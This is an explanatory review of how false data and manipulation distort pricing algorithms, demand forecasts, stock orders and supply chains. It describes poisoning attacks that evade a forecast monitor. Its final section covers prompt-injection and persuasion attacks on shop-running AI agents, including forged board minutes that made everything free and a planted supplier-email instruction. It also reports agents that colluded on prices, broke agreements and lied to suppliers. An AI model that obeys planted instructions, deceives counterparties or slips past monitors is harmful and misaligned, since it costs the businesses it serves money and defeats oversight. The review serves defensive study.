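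Castiglioni and Stradi also proved that if a seller doesn't know C and wants its regret to include only a multiple of C, with high probability, the rest of the regret can't be fundamentally lower than log² T. Their method is far too slow for a shop because its running time grows as T^d, which is on the order of a trillion steps with 10,000 rounds and three features.

The missing constants also matter. Adding up the terms in Kalupahana and colleagues' proof gives a regret of at most about 19C + 5 log T + 3 when the seller knows C. In the kettle example, falsifying 1% of the 10,000 records could then cost the seller up to about 1,970, or 28% of the ideal revenue. When the seller doesn't know C, the bound is about 4,400 at 99% confidence, even with no false records. Over a million rounds, that bound is about 7,800 out of a possible 700,000, which is a much more useful guarantee. The proofs are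 designed to establish the right growth rate rather than tight constants, so actual losses should usually be well below these bounds.

### Buyers who pretend to want less

A buyer can also mislead a seller without falsifying any record, by consistently acting like someone who values the product less. In *The Limits of Optimal Pricing in the Dark*, Dawkins, Han and Xu (2021) work out the best way to do this for a single buyer who purchases in quantity and knows the seller's costs. The seller can't distinguish this buyer from one who really values the product less, so it sets the price that would be most profitable if the lower valuation were real.

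In one of their examples, x units are worth 64√x to the buyer and cost the seller x². If the buyer is honest, the seller charges 16 a unit and sells four, making a profit of 48 while the buyer gains 64. The buyer's best pretence is to act as if each unit were worth 8, up to a maximum of four. The seller then charges 8 and still sells four units, but its profit falls to 16 and the buyer's gain rises to 96. The buyer can't profitably pretend to value the units even less, because the seller would then prefer to sell fewer.

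The seller does worse if its unit costs fall as volume grows, as they might for a retailer that gets bulk discounts, because the buyer can then push the seller's profit to zero. More flexible pricing doesn't necessarily help. Dawkins and colleagues found that letting the seller offer quantity discounts left the outcome unchanged, and that an intermediate set of pricing schemes could make the seller worse off because the prices fitted the pretended valuation too closely. But they also proved that finding even a roughly optimal pretence across many goods is computationally intractable in general.

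The result fits a large wholesale customer better than one shopper among many. A shopper who values the kettle at 0.70 and refuses it at 0.50 gives up a gain of 0.20, while most of the benefit of a lower price goes to other people. Pretending to value a product less makes sense mainly for buyers who come back often, or for an organised group such as resellers.

Huh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, study several buyers who may misreport their valuations to influence future prices. They find the problem most serious when the same buyers return. The regret guarantee for their learning method holds no matter how buyers misreport in their own interest, but it assumes the seller sees reported valuations, which are much more informative than sales or refusals.

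### Shoppers who game personalised prices

Personalised pricing makes it more attractive to pretend to be sensitive to price, because the shopper who pretends gets the lower price. *Beating the Algorithm* (Li and Li, 2023) describes shoppers who leave goods in an online basket because they know firms often email coupons to people who abandon a purchase. Uber riders have requested quotes and rejected them to look more sensitive to price.

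In Li and Li's theoretical model, a firm sells to high-value and low-value customers. It has data on some of them and charges a different price to each group it identifies. High-value customers can spend time or effort to make their data look like a low-value customer's.

In one of their numerical examples, half the customers are high-value, half are low-value, and the firm has data on half of all customers. With honest data, it charges high-value customers 1.50, low-value customers 1.00 and customers it can't identify 1.25. No high-value customer pays to be disguised as low-value if the disguise costs more than about 0.44, but all of them do if it costs less than about 0.20. The firm then learns nothing from the "low-value" label, so it charges everyone with that label 1.25, including genuine low-value customers, who pay 25% more than before. Tools that make a disguise cheaper can therefore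 leave shoppers as a whole worse off.

The firm's best response may be to collect less data. If a disguise costs 0.30 in the same example, the firm does best with data on 34% of customers, even if more data would be free. High-value customers are then too unlikely to face the high price for a disguise to be worth its cost. This only works if customers know how much data the firm collects. If they don't, the firm collects data on everyone, customers expect this, and all the high-value customers disguise themselves.

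The profit at stake in this example is small. Fully accurate data on every customer would raise the firm's profit by only 4% over charging everyone a single price, and the 34% strategy raises it by 1.4%. A retailer that charges all customers the same price, as Walmart promises to do, loses nothing to this kind of disguise.

Porat, in *Bargaining with Algorithms*, argues that shoppers can use the same behaviour to regain some bargaining power. In a randomised online experiment, Porat offered participants a $10 gift card over several rounds, and an algorithm set the price based on their earlier purchase decisions.

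### Fake feedback for software that tests several prices

A retailer that tests a few fixed prices might use a bandit algorithm, which tries several options and shifts towards the one with the highest reward. For a kettle, the options might be $24, $26 and $28, and the reward might be the revenue per visitor.

One common version, UCB (upper confidence bound), gives every option a score and picks the highest:

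score = average reward + 3σ√(ln t / N)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of results recorded for the option, σ measures how much rewards vary, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus that makes the algorithm return to options it has rarely tried. But while an option goes untried, its bonus grows so slowly that it takes from round 1,000 to round one trillion to double.

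The attack in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) exploits that slowness. The attacker adds fake bad results to every option except the one it wants to promote. These results lower the other options' averages and shrink their bonuses by raising N, the number of results recorded for each. Once an option's score is low enough, the algorithm stops trying it and so gathers no honest results that could raise the score again.

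In most earlier attacks on bandit algorithms, the attacker was assumed to be able to change real feedback in every round. Zeng and colleagues assume the attacker can only add fake results within the normal range, such as a one-star rating. They prove that the number of fakes needed against the UCB algorithm grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, and that related attacks work against two other common algorithms, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy.

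In a simulation with average ratings for ten real films, an attacker used fake data to try to make the UCB algorithm recommend the least popular film. Over a million rounds, UCB recommended it 99.68% of the time. Adding the fake data in batches of at most ten, to look less suspicious, worked equally well. When the attacker added the same amount at random times, UCB recommended the film only 0.02% of the time.

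In the successful attacks, the attacker waited until each competing film had about 346 results. The number of fake results the attacker needs depends on how far the average has to fall. For example, lowering the average of 346 genuine results from 0.60 to 0.20 takes 692 fake zeros.

This would be harder to do to a shop, because a fake shopper can react only to the price on display, whereas a fake user can rate any film at any time. To choose the right moment, the attacker also needs to know the number of results and the average reward for each option, and a retailer doesn't publish its sales at each price. But the attacker can produce the worst possible result for free by visiting without buying, provided the software counts visits as well as sales.

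Genuine feedback from other sources would also weaken the attack. Zeng and colleagues note that if such feedback on a suppressed option keeps arriving at a steady rate, the attacker may have to keep adding fake feedback at a steady rate too. A retailer could keep genuine feedback coming by always testing every price on a fixed share of visitors, but it would permanently lose revenue on the worse prices. The simulated algorithm had no filtering or auditing, and the proofs don't cover bandits that use product or customer features.

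### What the theorems leave out

Real shoppers don't all value a kettle at $28. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report Kleinberg and Leighton's proof that the best possible regret rises from log log T to √T if valuations vary at random, and to T^(2/3) if they can change arbitrarily. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, these are about 4, 100 and 464. Ordinary differences between honest shoppers can therefore cost a seller more than a few dozen false records can.

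Noisy demand makes a single false record much less harmful than in the binary-search example. If 150 of 500 visitors buy at $28, one extra fake refusal lowers the estimated purchase rate from 30% to 29.9%. But noise also weakens the endpoint check, because an unexpected sale at a high price may come from a customer who especially likes the kettle. The retailer has to compare purchase rates instead, and an attacker who keeps those rates within their normal range is hard to detect.

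The basic model has one product and unlimited stock. A large retailer may share data between thousands of products, so a false record for one kettle can affect the prices of similar kettles. An attacker could pick a product that rarely sells, where a few false records outweigh the honest ones. Limited stock creates another source of error, for example when bots hold goods in baskets and genuine buyers can't purchase them.

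The corruption budget counts false records regardless of their cost to the attacker. A fake refusal at $28 is free, but a fake purchase at $32 costs the attacker $32. Pushing a price down is therefore usually much cheaper than pushing it up, which suits resellers better than a rival that wants the shop to overcharge. The regret formula also leaves out the revenue the retailer receives from a fake purchase, so it overstates the harm if the attacker really pays and keeps the kettle.

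Returns reduce that difference. A buyer who returns the kettle gets most or all of the $32 back, and the retailer may have to pay for shipping and handling. The theorems treat every record as final, whereas a retailer can delete a returned purchase from its sales data. But if the software updates its prices daily and the kettle comes back after 30 days, the false sale will already have influenced 30 prices.

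## How can false sales data change a forecast and the order that follows?

False sales records can distort a retailer's orders as well as its prices. The size of the ordering error depends on how the software turns a forecast into an order quantity.

For goods that a shop can sell only for a short time, such as fresh food for a weekend, the textbook method for choosing an order size is the newsvendor calculation. It balances the profit lost on a missed sale against the loss on an unsold unit. Suppose a product costs the shop £3, sells for £5, and can be cleared for £1 if left over. A missed sale and an unsold unit then each lose the shop £2, so adding a unit to the order is worthwhile whenever that unit is more likely to sell than not. Each added unit is less likely to sell than the one before, because the 100th sells only if customers want at least 100 and the 101st only if they want at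 least 101. The best order is therefore the median of the forecast, the level that demand is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

With other prices, the shop aims for a different point in the forecast:

chance that the order covers demand = (price − cost) / (price − resale value)

In this example, the ratio is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. If the product sold for £9, the ratio would be 0.75, and the shop would order enough to meet demand three times out of four.

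An attacker can change the order by shifting the middle of the forecast or, for many products, by changing its spread. Suppose the forecast centres on 136 units with a standard deviation of 12. At a price of £9, the best order is about 144. If erratic false records doubled the standard deviation, the best order would rise to about 152, even with average sales unchanged. At £5, the best order is the median, so it would stay at 136.

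### A supermarket's weekend order

*Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021) traces the effect of false sales records on a stock order. In the paper, a supermarket has 70 days of sales figures for one product and must decide how much to stock for the coming Friday, Saturday and Sunday. Its forecasting model allows for a trend and a weekly pattern, and updates its probabilities after each day's sales. With unaltered data, the best order is 136 units.

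The attacker, who could be an insider, knows the model and can falsify the last three weeks of sales. The attacker cuts the order to 116 by making the product look less popular.

Naveiro describes the attacker's goal as a cut of at least 20%, but the stated target of 116 is about 15% below 136. A 20% cut would give a target of about 109.

The printed profit formula also mistakenly counts a profit on every unit customers want, even when the supermarket has run out. If customers want 200 units and the shop has 136, it can earn £2 on only 136 of them. Taken literally, the formula would make the best order zero, since extra stock could never add a sale. The equation Naveiro uses to calculate the orders does cap sales at the stock available, so the error doesn't affect the results.

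Naveiro doesn't state the prices behind these orders. With the £5, £3 and £1 used above, and demand averaging 136 with a standard deviation of 12, ordering 116 would reduce the expected profit from about £253 to £231. Ordering 129 would reduce it by only about £3, because the shop would miss some sales but also have fewer leftovers.

### Why the monitor missed it

The supermarket also runs a monitor that checks whether its forecasting model still fits the data. Each day, the monitor computes a Bayes factor, which is the probability the model assigned to the recorded sales divided by the probability an alternative model assigned to them. A Bayes factor well below 1 means the alternative predicted that day's sales better.

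One bad day may be chance, so the monitor also multiplies the ratios over consecutive days and looks for the worst recent run:

today's score = today's ratio × (yesterday's score or 1, whichever is smaller)

Suppose the ratio is 0.75 every day, which would be unremarkable on any single day. After five days the score is 0.24, and after six it is 0.18. If the supermarket had set its alarm at 0.2, it would go off on the sixth day. The cap at 1 stops a long run of good forecasts from hiding a later run of bad ones.

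Naveiro's attacker knows about the monitor and searches for false figures that keep the monitor's lowest score as high as possible while still producing an order of 116. The search starts with one set of false figures and keeps trying variations. The best set lowered reported sales gradually over three weekends. After a small drop on the first weekend, the model lowered its forecast for the second, so another small drop was again close to the prediction. The monitor's scores were about the same as with unaltered data.

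Naveiro then tried to hide the attack by changing the data as little as possible in total. This also brought the order down to 116, but it set off the monitor because the search ignored whether each day's figure fitted the forecast made just before it. Even slight changes can look like a sudden break in demand if they all go in the same direction. A retailer that checks only for large changes could therefore miss the gradual attack, even though that attack alters the data more overall.

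In another of Naveiro's experiments, the attacker could only add false records, which is closer to what a fake shopper can do. An advertising company pays 100 to place an advert on a web page and earns 0.95 per visitor, so it needs about 105 visitors to break even. Without the false records, the forecast was about 80. An insider added a few fake connections in each of the last 20 periods before the decision, and the forecast for 50 periods later rose above 105. Again, the monitor's scores barely changed. The model projected recent growth forward, which probably explains why a small recent increase raised the forecast so much.

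### Neural networks and foundation models

Newer forecasting software often uses neural networks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six foundation models in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* Developers train these models on data from many fields, and a retailer can then use one to forecast its own sales without training it further.

The researchers tested the models on eight datasets, including one with 118 series of sales figures. They gave each model 128 past values and altered between a quarter and all of them. In one version, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which way to change each value to make the forecast as wrong as possible. In the other, the attacker can only try a change, look at the new forecast and keep the change if the error grew.

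The table shows results for the sales data. Normal error is the total size of the forecasting errors divided by total actual sales, so 0.80 means the errors added up to 80% of sales. The increases are averages over 16 attack sizes.

| Model | Normal error | Increase when the attacker has the parameters | Increase when the attacker only sees forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.80 | 4,528% | 399% |
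| TabPFN-TS | 1.44 | not tested | 217% |
| TimeMoE | 0.87 | 8% | 71% |
| Chronos | 0.75 | not tested | 58% |
| Moirai | 1.29 | 116% | 40% |
| UniTS | 0.83 | 146% | 23% |

TimesFM was among the most accurate models on genuine data but by far the easiest to mislead. Chronos was slightly more accurate on these sales figures and much harder to mislead. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer versions may behave differently.

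The changes could be large. Zhang and colleagues capped them at between 0.25 and 1 times the variance of the data, which is the square of the standard deviation. If a product's daily sales have a standard deviation of six units, the variance is 36, so the attacker could add or remove up to 9 units on a single day under the lowest cap and up to 36 under the highest. A shop that usually sells 20 units a day would probably notice changes of that size.

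An attacker who wants a particular order has to move the forecast to a particular value. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried to steer the forecasts towards chosen targets, and averaged the results over all eight datasets. When they tried to halve TimesFM's whole forecast, it moved about 70% of the way if they had access to the model's parameters and 61% if they didn't. The same attack moved UniTS's and Chronos's forecasts further from the target.

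Changing only part of a forecast was harder than changing all of it. When the researchers had no access to the models' parameters and aimed at just the first or last quarter of the forecast, they failed to move any model towards the target. An attacker who wants to ruin a single week's order might find it easier to distort the forecast for the whole month.

The most recent values usually had the most influence on the forecast, so an attacker who gains access late can often distort it without changing older records. Giving a model more history didn't solve the problem, and extending the history from 128 values to 512 raised the error more than sevenfold when the attacker knew the model's parameters and could alter half the values.

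### What electricity forecasts show

*Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a broad review of the field, lists retail among the areas where false data could corrupt forecasts, but most of the attacks it describes target forecasts of electricity demand. Grid operators use these forecasts to decide which power stations to run the next day, much as a shop uses a sales forecast to decide what to stock.

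An attacker may be able to distort a forecast without changing the demand records. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) altered only the temperatures that a forecasting model received from an online weather service. They trained three kinds of neural network on Swiss data, and these normally had errors of 1.5% to 1.7%. False temperatures within 4°F of the originals raised the errors to between 9% and 13%.

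The attacker in these tests didn't know the models' parameters. One method was to train a substitute model on the same historical data and design the attack using that model. The other was to send the real model many slightly different inputs and watch how its forecasts changed. Retailers that use weather data in their forecasts may be open to the same kind of attack, though temperature probably affects kettle sales less than it affects electricity demand.

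Chen and colleagues then fed the false forecasts into a simulated grid with seven generators. When the attacker made demand look too low, the operator scheduled too few generators and had to cut off some customers on 19 to 22 of the 70 days tested. Making demand look too high mainly wasted money on unnecessary generation. Similarly, a forecast that is too low does a retailer more harm than one that is too high when a missed sale costs it more than an unsold unit.

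The clearest evidence on how a bad forecast leads to a bad decision comes from *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (July 2026). Kortmann and Cramer studied factories that save money by using more electricity when it is cheap. A neural network forecasts the next day's hourly electricity prices in Germany from the previous day's prices and from forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. A second program then chooses the cheapest production schedule that meets the day's target.

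The researchers compared two attacks on the forecasting model's inputs. One pushed the price forecast as far as possible from its original values. The other tried to make the forecast swap the day's cheap and expensive hours. The first attack caused forecasting errors two to three times as large, but the second did more financial harm.

Suppose electricity will cost €40, €60 and €80 in three successive hours, and a factory runs in the hour with the lowest forecast price. If an attacker adds €30 to each forecast, the factory still chooses the cheapest hour. If the attacker instead swaps the first and last forecasts, the average error is slightly smaller, at about €27, but the factory runs in the most expensive hour.

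Kortmann and Cramer judged that a person might overlook input changes of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation. The table shows what the upside-down attack cost four simulated factories in November 2024, at that level and five times that level.

| Product or process | Normal saving from flexible production | Extra cost, hard-to-notice attack | Extra cost, obvious attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
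| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

All four factories kept more than 90% of their savings under the hard-to-notice attack, even though the attacker knew the forecasting model's parameters. Under the obvious attack, the aluminium plant would have done better by ignoring the forecast and running at a constant rate.

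The damage also depended on the season. In a separate test on a generic factory, even the obvious attack left some of the savings intact in summer, when strong sunshine gave daily prices a pattern that was hard to reverse. In winter, it wiped out nearly all of the savings. Kortmann and Cramer think a more sophisticated attack might cause larger losses, since theirs followed a simple rule of thumb.

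These results don't apply directly to a shop. Adding the same amount to every hourly price leaves a factory's schedule unchanged, but adding 20 units to a sales forecast adds 20 units to a newsvendor order. A chain dividing a fixed delivery between its stores is a closer comparison. Each store still gets the same share if false data raises every store's forecast by 20%, but if the data raises one store's forecast and lowers another's, stock goes to the wrong stores while the chain's total forecast still looks accurate.

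Blocking data can work as well as falsifying it. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (Xu and Teng, 2023) simulated an attacker who could cut off up to six weather inputs to an electricity demand forecast. The operator filled each gap with zero or with the input's average value. When the aim was to lower the forecast, blocking inputs was more effective than every falsification attack tested, even when the operator used averages, and using zeros made the damage worse. Blocking three inputs was usually enough. Retail software would make the same kind of mistake if it treated a missing sales report as a day without sales.

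### How a false signal grows upstream

A false sale can also affect businesses that never see the shop's records. Suppose a shop sells 100 units of a product every week. It orders from a warehouse, which orders from a supplier. Each business predicts that next week's demand will match this week's and tries to hold one week's stock. In week 2, someone adds ten false sales to the shop's records.

The shop orders 110 units to replace its recorded sales, plus ten more because its stock target has risen from 100 to 110. The warehouse receives an order for 120 and applies the same rule, so it orders 140. The supplier then makes 180.

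| Week | Recorded sales | Shop orders | Warehouse orders | Supplier makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| 3 | 100 | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 110 | 140 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

False sales equal to 10% of one week's demand have raised production by 80% and then stopped it for a week. Researchers call these growing swings in orders the bullwhip effect. Economists have written about it for over a century, according to *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), an encyclopedic review article. The costs of the bullwhip effect listed there include spare production capacity, extra stock, inefficient transport, and hiring and firing.

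The example exaggerates the effect because every business reacts fully to a single week. If each moved its forecast only a fifth of the way towards the latest figure, the supplier would make about 117 units in week 2. But false sales that continue for months still affect slower forecasts.

Businesses can also reduce the bullwhip effect by sharing the shop's sales figures, so that no firm has to guess demand from another's orders. In the example, if all three businesses based their stock targets on the shop's recorded sales, the supplier would make 140 units in week 2. But the false figure would then reach all three directly.

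Cannella, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Demand Sharing Inaccuracies in Supply Chains*, simulated errors in the demand figures shared among a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer. Each period, the shared figure was wrong by a random amount, up to 10% or 20% in either direction. The errors made both orders and stock levels swing more widely. They did the most harm when real demand was steady, probably because most of the apparent changes in demand were then false.

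These errors were random, whereas an attacker would choose the direction and timing of each error. If ten sales were added one week and removed the next, the errors would largely cancel out, but they would add up if ten were added every week. Cannella and colleagues point out that firms may deliberately distort shared information for their own benefit.

Simulations of security breaches have focused on missing or late information. Rasnick and Chatfield, in *Information Blackouts in a Multi-Echelon Supply Chain Simulation*, found that losing order histories for just one to three periods amplified the bullwhip effect. *Investigation of the effect of e-platform information security breaches* modelled breaches that delayed the data a retailer, a wholesaler and a manufacturer shared through an online platform. It concluded that businesses should prioritize faster repairs. Flexible ordering rules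 also helped, especially for firms outside the data-sharing arrangement.

A natural next step would be to simulate how the effects of Naveiro's gradual falsification pass through several businesses. *Deepbullwhip* (2026), an open-source simulator with interchangeable forecasting methods and ordering rules, should make such a simulation easier to build.

### Could someone really falsify the records?

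Shoppers can add purchases to a retailer's records and later cancel or return them, but they can't delete other people's. Deleting sales to lower the supermarket's order, as Naveiro describes, would probably require an employee, contractor or intruder with permission to change the sales database.

Naveiro also assumes an unusually well-informed attacker, who knows the forecasting model, the supermarket's profit calculation and all the honest sales figures, including those for the three weeks under attack. A real insider would have to choose Friday's false figure before knowing Saturday's sales. Naveiro suggests studying attackers who know less and decide day by day.

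An attacker uses much of that knowledge to avoid detection. Anyone who knows that forecasts follow sales can lower an order by recording fewer sales, but a crude attempt is more likely to trigger a monitor. Foundation models may make a careful attack easier, because developers have published the parameters of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. An attacker could practise on an identical copy, but would still need the retailer's sales history to make the practice realistic.

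Stock counts provide another check. Suppose the supermarket sells 136 units at £5 each, but an insider changes the record to 116. The system then shows 20 units that aren't on the shelf, and the shop has taken £100 more than its recorded sales explain. Theft could explain the missing units, but not the extra money.

The 20 nonexistent units can make the shortage worse until someone counts the shelf. If the falsified forecast sets the target stock at 116 units and the system subtracts the 20 it wrongly lists as available, it orders only 96. False extra sales make the system show too little stock and order more, so a count then finds a surplus. A shop that counts its stock every three months could easily miss either kind of attack while it is happening if it lasts three weeks.

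A better-placed insider would change only the copy of the till records that the forecasting software reads. The accounts would still balance and the stock count would be right, so the retailer would have to compare the two sets of sales figures to find the fraud.

A simpler way to push orders up is to buy the product. A supplier that receives £3 for each unit and buys it back at £5 pays a net £2 and gets the goods back. Raising weekend sales by 20 units would therefore cost the supplier £40, and it would have to collect the goods. The till records, payments and stock counts would all agree, because the sales were real. The retailer would make its usual profit until the supplier stopped buying, but would then have about 20 more units than its real customers wanted.

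## Can AI agents that set prices or order stock be talked into bad deals?

To mislead a conventional forecasting model, an attacker has to falsify its data. A language-model agent also reads ordinary text, so a customer or supplier may be able to get a better deal just by telling it a persuasive story.

The model behind a pricing or ordering agent receives a block of text containing the manager's instructions, the conversation so far and anything the agent has looked up. It generates a reply or a command, such as setting a kettle's price to $22, and ordinary software carries out the command. A stranger's email can end up in the same text as the manager's instructions. Developers train models to give the manager's words more weight, but the training doesn't always work.

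In direct persuasion, a customer argues, pleads or lies until the agent lowers a price or gives something away. A repricing rule is immune to this because it cannot process a customer's arguments.

An attacker can use prompt injection without talking to the agent, by planting instructions in a product listing, a review, a supplier's email or an invoice that the agent reads while doing another job.

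An attacker can also misuse permissions the agent inherited from an employee. If an agent works under a purchasing manager's login, it can place any order the manager could. A shop assistant who isn't allowed to order $10,000 of stock might get the agent to do it, and the order would appear to come from the manager. The shop trials haven't yet tested this separately.

### The one-dollar car

In December 2023, a chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, agreed to sell a large SUV for $1. A user, Chris Bakke, had told it to agree with everything he said and to call each reply a legally binding offer. No car changed hands. The chatbot could only produce text, so it could not change a price or complete a sale.

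By 2024 some online shops were letting chatbots negotiate actual prices with customers. Fortune (2024) reported that a London software engineer got 8% off a mattress by bargaining with one called Nibble, and that the tricks that had worked on earlier chatbots apparently didn't work on it.

### An office shop run by an agent

The best-documented trials come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler and restocked the shop.

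The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused requests for harmful instructions, but employees easily talked it into issuing many discount codes. It then let others use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When one employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount if 99% of its customers were staff, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

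Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant such requests. This is a bigger problem in a shop, where the person asking often benefits at the shop's expense.

In a second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It showed the agent what each item had cost and made it check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, but no new defences against manipulation. Discounts then fell by about 80%, giveaways halved, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

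The chief executive agent may not have helped much. It denied more than 100 requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale instead of part of it. Both agents used the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic found the compulsory checks on prices and delivery times much more useful.

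Employees still found ways to mislead the agents. One asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose. A rise to $0.80 would have cost the shop $60. The contract would also have broken a 1958 US law against trading onion futures, and the agents dropped it only after another employee warned them.

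Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for the chief executive agent. Claudius accepted the claim. It then confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive and announced that staff had elected a colleague called Mihir to run the business, so the project's supervisors had to step in.

### The newsroom vending machine

In November 2025, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists test a similar machine for three weeks. It started with a balance of $1,000, according to Futurism. Joanna Stern, who wrote about the trial in an article republished by To Vima, stocked it by hand.

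The first version used the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. It stuck to its rules while only a few people could message it, but became easier to sway after nearly 70 journalists joined the conversation. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, persuaded it over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a one-day free-for-all. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then cited a fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging, after which all prices dropped to zero.

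The agent also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, then gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and added a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash. At first it rejected requests for lower prices. Long then forged a company document that made fun and joy for the paper's staff part of the company's mission, as well as minutes in which a board suspended Seymour Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour Cash about the board's decision, Seymour Cash eventually accepted it, and everything was free again. Seymour Cash was a weak check on Claudius partly because it learned of the decision from Claudius.

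Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long history of messages may have filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. That would have made it easier for the model to lose track of its goals and rules. The model also had fewer safeguards than the public versions of Claude.

### From a supplier's email to a wrong order

Suppose a retailer's agent reorders kettles every Monday after reading the forecast of 70 sales a week, the stock count of 90 and the supplier's latest emails. Under the retailer's usual rule, it should order 80, but a prompt injection could lead it to place the wrong order.

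One email gives a delivery date, followed by a line that looks like a note from the retailer's head office requiring an order of 400 kettles this week. The software copies the whole email into the model's input alongside the manager's real instructions. The model treats the extra line as another instruction and generates an order for 400. The ordering system checks that the agent's account may buy kettles and that the cost is within its spending limit, then sends the order. At $20 each, the kettles cost $8,000 instead of $1,600, and the 320 extra ones will take more than four weeks to sell.

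Checking the sales data wouldn't reveal this attack, because the sales records, forecast and stock count are all correct. The retailer would have to notice the unusual order or trace it back to the email.

The supplier could also lie that its factory was about to close for a month, which could fool a human buyer too. But most human buyers would find it odd if a supplier's email contained instructions supposedly from their own head office.

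### Planted text in a simulated market

Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) measured how planted text affects buying agents in *Magentic Marketplace*. They simulated markets in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors, the larger market having 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each buying agent had to find the business that met all its customer's requirements at the lowest price, much as a retailer's agent might choose between suppliers.

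The researchers tested five kinds of manipulation in the businesses' descriptions:

- fake awards and certificates
- invented reviews and claims of popularity
- scare stories about competitors
- an instruction to always choose this business
- a fake emergency alert that told agents to avoid named competitors

The manipulation attempts had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the fake emergency alert. The planted instructions often got GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the manipulative business. Ordinary sales tricks also led these three models to pay such businesses more. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

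A seller could also gain an advantage without deception by replying first. Buying agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. Sonnet 4.5 was among the worst, choosing the first offer every time in some tests. Taking the first offer does no harm if the others are no better, but an agent that doesn't wait for the other offers can't know whether they are better.

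Giving agents more options tended to make their choices worse. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 4% with GPT-4o. A seller might be able to exploit this by filling the search results with unsuitable listings, though Bansal and colleagues didn't test that.

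### When both sides use agents

An agent can also get a bad deal simply because the other side's agent is better at bargaining. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget, let Claude agents trade their belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The company also ran versions of the market where some employees had Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5.

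For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its results.

Employees whose agent was Haiku didn't seem to notice that they were getting worse deals. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for deals made by Opus. A retailer with a weaker agent than its suppliers could therefore lose a little on every order without knowing it. The trial wasn't designed to be adversarial, so it doesn't show how well these agents would handle fraud.

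Agents can also deceive each other. In July 2026 Andon Labs had three models run competing vending businesses in a simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price, then immediately undercut them, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, lied to suppliers and made a record profit of $11,182. A rival's agent might therefore talk a retailer's agent into keeping its price high, as well as exploiting its pricing rules.

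### Losses without an attacker

Agents also lose money when nobody is trying to trick them. In the first phase of Project Vend, a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also charged $3 for a drink that employees could get free from a neighboring fridge.

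The biggest drop in the shop's value came when the agent bought a lot of tungsten cubes and priced them below what it had paid. This case is harder to classify because employees had encouraged the craze for the cubes as a joke, but the agent had also quoted prices without checking the cost.

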